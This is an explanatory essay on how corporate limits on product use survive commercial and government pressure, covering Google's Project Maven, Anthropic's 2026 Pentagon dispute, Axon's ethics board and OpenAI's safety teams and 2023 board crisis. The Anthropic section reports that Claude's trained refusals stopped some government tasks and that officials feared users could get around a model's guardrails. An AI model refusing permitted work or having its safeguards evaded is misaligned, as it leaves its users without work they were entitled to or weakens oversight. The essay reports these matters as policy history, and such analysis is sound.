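The promises that lasted longest cost the buyers little for most of that time. Google had little to sell to armies in 2014, and Ben & Jerry's outspoken board was good publicity until its West Bank decision angered Unilever's investors. That decision became expensive almost at once and lasted 13 months, even though the contract behind it was the most detailed of all. How long a promise lasted is therefore a poor measure of how well the founders drafted it.

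The Ben & Jerry's directors could make trouble for Unilever, the company's owner, because they had a public platform, a plausible legal claim and the founders' support. Unilever took a year to act against their decision and then had to negotiate a settlement. But it could carry on with the transfer unless the directors quickly persuaded a judge to stop it. Four years after the first lawsuit, no judge had ruled on what the directors' veto covered.

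They had also relied for their defence on a board that the owner could take over. In 2022 the company sued Unilever because most of its directors voted to. Once the owner had removed those directors, this was no longer possible, and the former directors found they had no right to sue in the company's name. Meanwhile, the owner paid the chief executive, the foundation and the directors.

A stronger contract would have applied the veto to the owner's actions as well as the chief executive's, fixed the eligibility rules, and given an outside body the right to sue, with money set aside for this at the start. Unilever might have paid less for a company with those conditions, or bought another one. The alternative reported in April 2000 was to take Ben & Jerry's private at $38 a share, compared with Unilever's winning offer of $43.60. Cohen and Meadowbrook would each have held about 36 percent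 and Unilever the rest. The two would have needed no promises from Unilever, because together they could have outvoted it.

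## When the government wants the restricted use

A founder who holds most of the votes is safe from investors and unwanted buyers, but not from a government. Like any customer, a government can object to a restriction and buy elsewhere. It can also regulate the company's products, open investigations, and make other firms choose between doing business with the company and holding public contracts. Smith & Wesson lost the customers who were angry enough to leave, but an official can order customers to leave even if they don't object to the restriction.

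### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. Google supplied some of the software. The contract was worth about $9 million at first, but leaked emails showed that Google hoped the work would eventually bring in $250 million a year. When the news spread inside the company in early 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." About a dozen people resigned.

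That June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. Days later Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. He added that Google would still work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. In October the company dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the required certifications.

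In most of the cases so far, commercial pressure worked against a restriction. At Google, it led the company to adopt one, because machine-learning researchers were scarce and could easily find other jobs. The Pentagon had other suppliers, so it did not need to fight the restriction. Almost all the work continued without Google. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over much of it, and Maven grew into a major targeting system.

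Google's staff had less influence a few years later. In 2022 the company won a share of another Pentagon cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion across four firms. In 2024 it fired about fifty workers after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it deleted its pledges on weapons and surveillance after six years and eight months. Demis Hassabis, whose laboratory had obtained a ban on military use in 2014, wrote with his colleague James Manyika that democracies should lead the development of AI.

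Pichai remained chief executive throughout, but Google had come to want the work. There is no public evidence that any official demanded the deletion. That July the Pentagon awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, used records that The Intercept sued to obtain and described an "intimate relationship" between the military and all four companies.

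### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic willingly supplied the military and had loosened its usual terms for national security work, but its contracts still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person deciding. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Pentagon to include language in its AI contracts allowing "any lawful use". On February 24 he met Dario Amodei and gave him three days to accept that language. Amodei refused on February 26, according to the chronology in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

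The deadline passed at 5:01 p.m. on Friday, February 27. President Trump announced online that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth wrote that no military contractor, supplier or partner could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic," according to Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). He also directed his department to label the company a supply-chain risk. Neither man cited a law, according to *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026). The formal designations followed in March, under two statutes.

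Counting the threats and a later dispute over exports, the government used or considered seven powers against the company:

| Power | How it works | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a supplier | An agency can reject a company's terms and buy elsewhere | The Pentagon began replacing Claude |
| Presidential order | The president directs what federal agencies may use | Trump banned Claude, and a judge blocked the ban |
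| Defense procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | The defense secretary can keep a risky supplier out of sensitive military systems | Hegseth used it, and the same judge blocked it |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | An agency can exclude a supplier from its contracts and from subcontracted work on them | Hegseth used it, and an appeals court upheld it |
| Ban on contractors' other dealings | Military contractors must end all business with the company | Hegseth announced it, and the judge blocked it |
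| Defense Production Act of 1950 | The president can make companies accept and prioritize orders for national defense | Officials threatened to use it but did not |
| Export controls | The Commerce Department can restrict foreigners' access to a technology | It imposed them in June and later lifted them |

The ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic could have done the most damage. Anthropic gets much of its computing power from Amazon and Google, which both sell to the military. If the government had enforced Hegseth's words literally, both companies would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Amodei pointed out that two of the threats contradicted each other, because the risk label implied that Claude was a danger to national security, while using the Defense Production Act would have implied that it was essential.

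### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington because the two procurement laws have different rules on judicial review (Mayer Brown, 2026). On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court. On April 8, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation. The panel weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges deciding how the military gets its AI in wartime, according to MeriTalk.

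Lin issued her final ruling on August 27. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reported her finding that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing it, and had no real basis for thinking that the company would sabotage its own model. Her order permanently blocked the measures but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) treats this distinction as central to the ruling.

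Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. That law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" a product to spy on its users or disrupt its use. Nobody had shown that Anthropic planned sabotage, but in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Katsas wrote that the company trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas military operation. This left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

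The judges also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin thought it was punishing criticism, which the First Amendment forbids. The D.C. Circuit thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, which the court considered a legitimate reason. Both could be partly right, because the rulings covered different measures. Hegseth's order that contractors end even their private business with Anthropic looks much more like punishment than the Pentagon's decision about its own systems does.

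The timing weakens the government's case even for its own systems. The 2018 law normally requires the department to notify a supplier and let it respond before excluding it. The department skipped this step, citing urgency, yet gave itself 180 days to remove the product. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) said it did not receive the formal determination, dated March 3, until March 19. By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models. The 180 days ran out in early September, but *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on September 11 that the department was still moving classified work. Replacing software takes time, but a real fear of sabotage would have been a reason to switch it off sooner.

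The D.C. Circuit's ruling matters to other companies that restrict how their products are used. Makers of AI models routinely train them to refuse some requests, and the court accepted such refusals as evidence of a security risk even though Anthropic had been open about them. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, criticizes the ruling, partly because it leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

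On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts, mainly because of this record, that the court will take the case. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on November 20, so for now Anthropic has defeated the wider measures but remains shut out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

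### Should a supplier set limits on lawful use?

The Pentagon argued that the law determines what the military may do, and that elected officials, unlike a software company, answer to voters for how the military follows it. It also worried that a commander in the middle of an operation could not wait for a supplier to interpret a clause in its contract. The department added that the limits were unnecessary because existing law and military policy already covered both uses, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.

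Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. He said the company would not sell today's models to run weapons without a person in charge because they were not reliable enough and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that the law had not kept up with AI. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a model could combine millions of such records into a detailed profile of anyone.

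If the law already forbids both uses, the Pentagon would give up little by agreeing to the limits. But its policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and does not require a person to approve every strike. The department can also rewrite that policy itself, so Anthropic had good reason to want the limits in the contract. The Pentagon can reply that it objects to a supplier interpreting such limits, even for uses it has no plans to pursue. The quarrel over the overseas operation suggests that this was a real problem.

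The Pentagon's argument about democracy justifies choosing another supplier, but not barring a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to do its accounts. Congress, which is also elected, could settle either question with a law that Anthropic would have to follow.

Most outsiders who filed briefs in the appeal supported Anthropic, and only one outside brief supported the government. Anthropic's supporters included retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. They volunteered, so their briefs are poor evidence of what officers or AI workers generally think.

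### The terms OpenAI and others accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement protected the same principles, but the wording was different. The contract allowed all lawful uses and barred OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy required human control. OpenAI would run the models on its own cloud with its own safety filters, and some of its staff with security clearances would stay involved.

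Critics objected that these limits mostly repeated existing rules. Altman conceded the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy," and within days OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. xAI had already agreed to all lawful uses. Google reportedly signed a classified agreement in April. The agreement described domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human oversight as unintended uses, but gave Google no veto over the government's lawful decisions.

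Suppose a future secretary decides that a new kind of drone may choose its own targets, and no law forbids it. The limit on autonomous weapons in OpenAI's original wording would stop applying to that drone as soon as the policy changed, while Anthropic's terms would require the Pentagon to ask the company first. OpenAI could still refuse through its safety filters, but the D.C. Circuit has since treated refusals like that as a reason to exclude a supplier.

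The Pentagon had replacements ready, so Anthropic's refusal probably did little to reduce the military's use of AI. The refusal may have improved the terms slightly. OpenAI tightened its language under public criticism that would have been much weaker if Anthropic had quietly agreed.

### What the limits did not cover

The military had not yet removed Claude when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, the day after Trump's order. Palantir's Maven system reportedly ran Claude at the time. Newsweek (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reported that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

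Anthropic's terms would have allowed this use if people approved the strikes. The terms required a human decision but didn't set a minimum review time or say how much the human had to check. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, though many officers can review targets at once, so the rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each. A model could suggest the target and summarize the intelligence, and an officer who only glanced at the result would still satisfy the contract.

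Nobody has established publicly that Claude helped select the school. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

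Amodei's answer shows a weakness in the restriction. A supplier sees very little of what its customer does on classified systems, so Anthropic might never have found out if the military had violated either limit.

The other limit was also narrow. It protected Americans from mass surveillance but not foreigners, and it did not stop the military from using Claude to analyse intelligence or plan operations. Amodei took a large commercial risk to defend the two limits, but they did not cover most of what a military does with AI.

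### Export controls in June

In June the government objected to safeguards it thought were too weak. According to Semafor, White House officials worried that users could get around the guardrails on Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, and the company dismissed the concern. The administration then imposed export controls on a Friday, apparently June 12. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against the controls.

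Anthropic's prospectus, the document it gives investors before selling shares to the public, confirms the main facts. Reuters, which saw the prospectus before publication, reports in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) that the Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied, and restored them after the department lifted the controls. An investor newsletter from Weiss Ratings, *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, puts the suspension of Fable at nineteen days, after three days of wide access.

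The known facts don't settle whether the export controls were further retaliation against Anthropic, as some of its supporters may believe. Officials cited a security concern, and a government can consistently want full use of a model for its military while keeping it from foreigners. But suspicion is reasonable, because a judge later found that the same administration had illegally punished the company. Whatever the motive, the export order also took the products away from American customers.

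### Revenue and the warning to investors

Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million. Even if the department had spent all of it in one year, that would have been about 1.4 percent of the company's annualized revenue, which was roughly $14 billion in February. The larger danger was that other customers would leave. In March, Anthropic said it could lose billions of dollars (MLex, *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*), and some companies said they would stop using Claude in government work.

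Particle News reported that annualized revenue had instead reached $47 billion by about the start of June. Revenue might have grown even faster without the dispute, but Anthropic had more demand than its computers could easily serve, so it could give a departing customer's capacity to someone else. Defending the limits may also have won it business. Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States the weekend after the refusal, and Semafor thought that most of the company's fights with Washington had helped it recruit engineers. A company with falling sales, like Smith & Wesson in 2000, would have found the same exclusion much harder to survive.

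In the prospectus it published on October 26, Anthropic warned investors of "significant reputational harm" from the Pentagon dispute however the lawsuits end. Customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company also said that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action," as quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

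Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are not forecasts. Anthropic's warning is unusual because it says officials might single the company out for its opinions. The filing does not name Trump. Axios, as quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026), reported that the company has no plans to change its behaviour. New stockholders will have little power to force a change because the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust will keep control, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

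## Ethics boards and safety teams that can advise but not stop a product

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because its chief executive wanted to. In many companies, the people most worried about a product sit on an ethics board or a safety team and have to persuade an executive who may be eager to sell it. How much they can do depends on which of four powers the company grants them.

| Power | What the body can do with it | How managers can get round it |
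|---|---|---|
| See information | Learn about a product early and question the people building it | Tell the body late, or not at all |
| Spend money | Hire staff, run tests, buy computing time | Withhold the budget or cut it |
| Delay | Hold back a release until it finishes a review | Wait, or call the release a test |
| Veto | Stop the product | Replace the members or change the rules |

Boards and safety teams often need one power to make use of another. Ben & Jerry's directors could do little with their veto over licensing when Unilever kept the details of the Israeli deal from them. A safety team with a large budget but no power to delay a launch may finish an excellent study only after the product is released.

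### Axon's board and face recognition

Axon, the body-camera company that Kairos refused to supply, also makes Tasers and claims that more than 95 percent of American state and local police agencies use its technology. In 2018 its founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, set up a board of outside experts to advise the company on AI for policing. Most of the civil-rights advocates Axon invited declined. More than forty groups wrote to the new board that April, arguing that no safeguard could make live face recognition on body cameras acceptable.

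According to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), board members had good access to information, and Axon answered every question they asked. In return, they signed agreements to keep products in development confidential. They could discuss a product once Axon made it public but not if Axon dropped it, so they might never be able to tell anyone that they had talked the company out of a bad idea.

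The board had little money. Axon offered each member up to $15,000 a year and gave $20,000 to the Policing Project, a center at New York University that staffed the board. For eleven members, the total was at most $185,000, enough for meetings and reports but not for much independent testing. Axon also promised to discuss ethically risky products with the board before launching them, which gave the board limited power to delay them. It could not veto them, since its job was to advise and "not to formally approve particular products."

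In June 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify putting it on body cameras. It said that, at the least, nobody should deploy the technology until it was far more accurate and worked equally well across races and genders. It asked Axon to commit to not developing face-matching products. Smith agreed that Axon would not sell them on its body cameras "at this time," as Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech* reported.

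The advice was easy for Smith to accept because he had already told investors in August 2018 that the technology was too inaccurate for police to act on, according to Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras*. His promise was also narrower than the board's request, covering sales but not research. Still, the board got him to make a private judgment public and give reasons that outsiders could later hold him to.

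### The Taser drone

The board then spent more than a year on a proposal to mount a Taser on a drone. In the spring of 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a small trial, in which police could use the drone only where they might otherwise fire a gun. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) adds that the members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a trial would need.

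On May 24 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later, Smith announced that Axon was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings. *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (Barrett, 2022) describes a plan to install the drones in school ceilings and have a remote pilot launch one when a teacher pressed a panic button.

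Axon's ethics board had never considered this use of Taser-armed drones. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) quotes Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the board, as saying he "begged Rick not to go public" without consulting the members, a step Axon's own principles required.

By June 6 nine of the twelve members had resigned and Smith had paused the project. The board's vote had not stopped him, but the resignations and the public outcry did within four days. Their effects can't be separated, because a plan to put flying Tasers in classrooms might have caused an outcry without the board. Smith conceded that Axon had moved quickly. He also told Police Magazine that the delivery date he had given, a few years away, was never a real launch schedule.

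In September 2022, Axon set up a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. Open MIC, a group that campaigned against the drone, says the company restarted the project within months of pausing it. By April 2023 Axon was again publicly describing armed robots as an opportunity, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker.

The new council, which Axon calls independent, is weaker than the old board. According to The Markup, an Axon executive leads it, it advises on "a limited number of products per year," and Axon had not published the council's reports or operating principles. The old board's reports had disappeared from the company's website.

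### Both products since then

Axon began testing face recognition on body cameras in Edmonton, Canada, in December 2025. About 50 police officers wore cameras that compared faces with watch lists of 7,065 people. The officers did not see the matches on patrol, and trained reviewers checked them later. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) called the trial "early-stage field research," not a launch. He said Axon had resumed the work mainly because the software had become much more accurate and police still wanted it. He also said the new council had contributed its views.

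Strictly speaking, a trial does not break a promise not to sell, but Axon's own account suggests the technology still fails one of the old board's conditions. The company told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and camera angle can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin (*AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*). Friedman wanted Axon to publish the evidence that the software had improved. He supported testing in principle but objected that Axon had simply found an agency willing to go ahead.

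The old board had also wanted open public debate before any place adopted the technology. In Edmonton, the police commission reviewed the trial in September 2025 and had no objections, but Alberta's privacy commissioner received the required assessment on the day the police announced the trial. The police replied that they had to submit the assessment but did not need permission. The system also failed for a week, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. In April 2026 the commissioner was still reviewing the project, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026), and the police commission was waiting for a police report before taking any further step.

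The limit on face recognition therefore lasted about six and a half years before a field test. For the last three and a half, it stayed in place without the board that had recommended it, probably because the technology improved slowly and American cities were banning face recognition.

Nothing public suggests that Axon has sold a Taser drone, but it has not given up the idea. In October 2025 Axon's president, Josh Isner, described drones on school roofs that could fly to a shooter and fire without waiting for police to arrive, if TBPN Digest's *Axon president Josh Isner on AI-powered policing* (2025) summarizes the interview correctly. The former board members had recommended that a person always decide whether to use force. In a deal that may have nothing to do with Tasers, Axon agreed in November 2026 to invest $1.2 billion in the drone maker Skydio and become its exclusive distributor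 to North American public safety agencies, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026).

Meanwhile, schools have found other suppliers. CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* (2026) reported that schools in three states would get drones made by Mithril. According to Roebuck's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (2026), a Florida high school has installed drones with sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel, which remote pilots are supposed to fly to an attacker within 15 seconds. These drones carry pepper gel instead of Tasers, but they do the job Smith described in 2022, so Axon's delay did not keep armed drones out of schools.

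The resignations embarrassed Axon but did not visibly hurt its business. Smith still runs the company, which expected more than $1.5 billion in revenue in 2023. A shareholder proposal to end the drone project won 13.67 percent of the vote, according to PRI, an investor network.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

Axon's board could ask questions but had few resources. OpenAI promised far more to one of its safety teams, Superalignment, which it announced in July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led the team with the researcher Jan Leike. They set a four-year deadline to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than humans, and OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date."

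Those last words limited the promise. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The team would get 20 units, or five a year if spread evenly over the four years. If the company's total grew to 1,000 units, the team's 20 would be 2 percent of it. OpenAI also published no timetable, so it was hard to prove that it had fallen behind.

In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Leike partly confirmed this when he resigned that month, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Sam Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI has not published figures showing how much computing power the team received.

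The team's job was research, including a study of whether a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one, and it had no power to hold back a product. When Sutskever and Leike left within hours of each other, OpenAI dissolved the team ten months into its planned four years and moved the remaining members to other groups. Sutskever soon started another company.

John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the alignment work, then left for Anthropic that August. In October 2024 OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for much more powerful AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, who had also been one of the nine who resigned from Axon's board, left the company. OpenAI had started a newer group, Mission Alignment, in September 2024 to promote its mission inside and outside the company. It broke up the group in February 2026, gave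 its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist and called the change a routine reorganization.

OpenAI kept doing alignment research throughout, so a team's work could continue after the team ended. Placing safety researchers in product groups can even help, since they learn about problems earlier. But researchers spread across a company have no budget of their own, and their managers are responsible for shipping products.

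### The dispute over adult content

In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults starting that December. On the same day, OpenAI introduced a council of outside experts on well-being and AI, and said it would remain responsible for its own decisions.

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed the plan. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that she had told colleagues she feared it would harm users, and that she doubted the company could keep adult material away from teenagers or reliably block content that exploited children. OpenAI had fired her in early January.

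The company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Beiermeister called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false." No public evidence settles the matter. The timing makes retaliation possible, but the complaint could also have been unrelated to her opposition to the feature. Either way, OpenAI lost a senior opponent of the feature shortly before it was due to launch.

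Beiermeister was not the only one who objected. According to the Journal, the outside experts did so unanimously in January. The Journal also reported that the company's age-prediction system had at one point mistaken about 12 percent of minors for adults. If so, those minors could have reached the adult version without lying about their age.

OpenAI had already moved the launch from December to early 2026, and in March it postponed the launch again. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely after objections from staff and investors. Beiermeister lost her job, but the product she opposed did not come out as planned. Her advice may have helped, though the investors' doubts probably counted for more. They saw a risk to the company's reputation and little revenue to make up for it.

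### What advisers can achieve

Defenders of advisory bodies can point to results. Former members of Axon's board say their advice persuaded the company to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media and to adopt the limit on face recognition. They also learned what Axon, a large police supplier, was planning and could warn legislators about it. Axon might not have created the board in 2018 if its members had demanded a veto.

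The drone's long delay is weaker evidence of the ethics board's influence than it seems. Axon paused the project four and a half years ago but resumed work within a year, and Smith had never expected to deliver a drone quickly. The board's resignation probably delayed the project by months, and technical difficulty may explain the rest of the delay.

A public resignation brings the company bad publicity and may deter some recruits, so the threat of one gives advisers some influence while they stay. But they can resign only once, after which they lose their access to information and the company can choose more agreeable replacements.

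Advice has worked best when the executive already had doubts or when following it cost little. Smith distrusted face recognition before his board did, and OpenAI's investors saw little profit in erotica. The Axon board found that its advice had more effect before engineers had built anything, because changing a design later could cost too much. Advisers rarely stopped something the chief executive badly wanted. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop" because companies can ignore ethical advice when money is at stake.

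Even a short delay might have changed the drone affair. If Axon had been required to wait 30 days after telling its ethics board about a new use, Smith could not have announced the school drones nine days after Uvalde. The wait would have barely harmed the company, because the product was years away. But Smith had already promised to consult the board first, and nobody at Axon made him keep that promise.

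## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the limits of the power to dismiss

Unlike Axon's advisers, who could resign in protest but could not remove Rick Smith, OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss their chief executive. They dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he had his job back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

### A nonprofit in charge of a business

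Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." Altman later testified that they had not wanted any one person to control artificial general intelligence, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). A nonprofit has no stockholders to elect its directors, so OpenAI's directors chose their own successors. State attorneys general, who supervise charities, were the main officials who could sue the directors for abandoning the charity's purpose.

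In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said its primary duty was to humanity. It also made an unusual commitment to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified, and it has never publicly said that one did.

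Donations could not pay for the computers OpenAI needed. The founders had announced pledges of $1 billion, but less than $140 million arrived. In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. If a $10 million investment came to be worth $3 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit $2 billion. But the cap had no effect until an investor had made a hundredfold gain, so it did little to reduce the pressure to grow before then.

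The nonprofit's board governed the for-profit arm and owed its duty to the mission. In the arm's operating agreement, OpenAI told investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation." Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft, which committed about $13 billion from 2019 onwards, had no seat on the board. Formally, the directors could dismiss the chief executive without consulting Microsoft, the staff or anyone else.

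### Five days in November 2023

Three directors left the board during 2023, leaving six. Brockman was the chair, and Altman and Sutskever, the chief scientist, were also members. The other three did not work for OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner studied AI policy at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever later testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman.

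On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman over a video call. In a public statement, they accused him of being "not consistently candid in his communications" with the board, but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned within hours. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did. Three senior researchers quit that night.

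The next day OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the dismissal was not a response to wrongdoing or to the company's financial, safety or security practices. He blamed a breakdown in communication. Investors started pressing for Altman's return. According to Sutskever's testimony, the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded, but no merger followed.

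Altman spent much of Sunday negotiating at OpenAI's offices, wearing a visitor's badge, but the talks failed. By then Murati wanted Altman back, and that night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Around midnight Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research group at Microsoft.

On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow the two men unless the directors reinstated them and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. About 500 of the roughly 770 employees had signed by the morning, and more than 700 by the evening. The signers included Murati and Sutskever, who wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

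The board kept its legal power after Sutskever's reversal. With Altman and Brockman gone, it had four members, and the other three could still outvote him. They gave in anyway, late on Tuesday, November 21. They could still bargain, because only the board could appoint new directors. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo kept his and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board, and Altman accepted an outside investigation.

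### The case against Altman

The directors' reasons came out slowly. In May 2024 Toner told a podcast that Altman had withheld information from the board for years. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund. She also accused him of misinforming the board about the company's safety processes. She said he had tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Altman has said only that he should have handled a dispute with a former director more gracefully.

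Sutskever gave his account under oath in October 2025, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever admitted that he had relied on her account of some events without checking with the other people involved.

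The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm found that the old board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman rejoined the board that month. OpenAI never published the full report, so outsiders cannot check how the investigators dealt with Toner's complaint about safety processes.

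Dismissal was almost the only way the nonprofit board could enforce any restriction on a chief executive who ignored it, and the 2023 vote tested that power. The directors were not trying to hold back a product, so no restriction depended on the vote.

### What the directors lacked

| What the board needed | Who had it | Could preparation have supplied it? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Microsoft and other investors | Hardly |
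| Staff loyalty | Altman | Partly, if senior managers had agreed beforehand |
| Computing capacity | Microsoft | No |
| A public explanation | The directors | Yes |

The employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation earlier that year. Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. Microsoft reportedly offered to match the employees' pay, but Altman's return was the surest way to rescue the share sale. Many employees also admired Altman, and some probably signed because their colleagues had.

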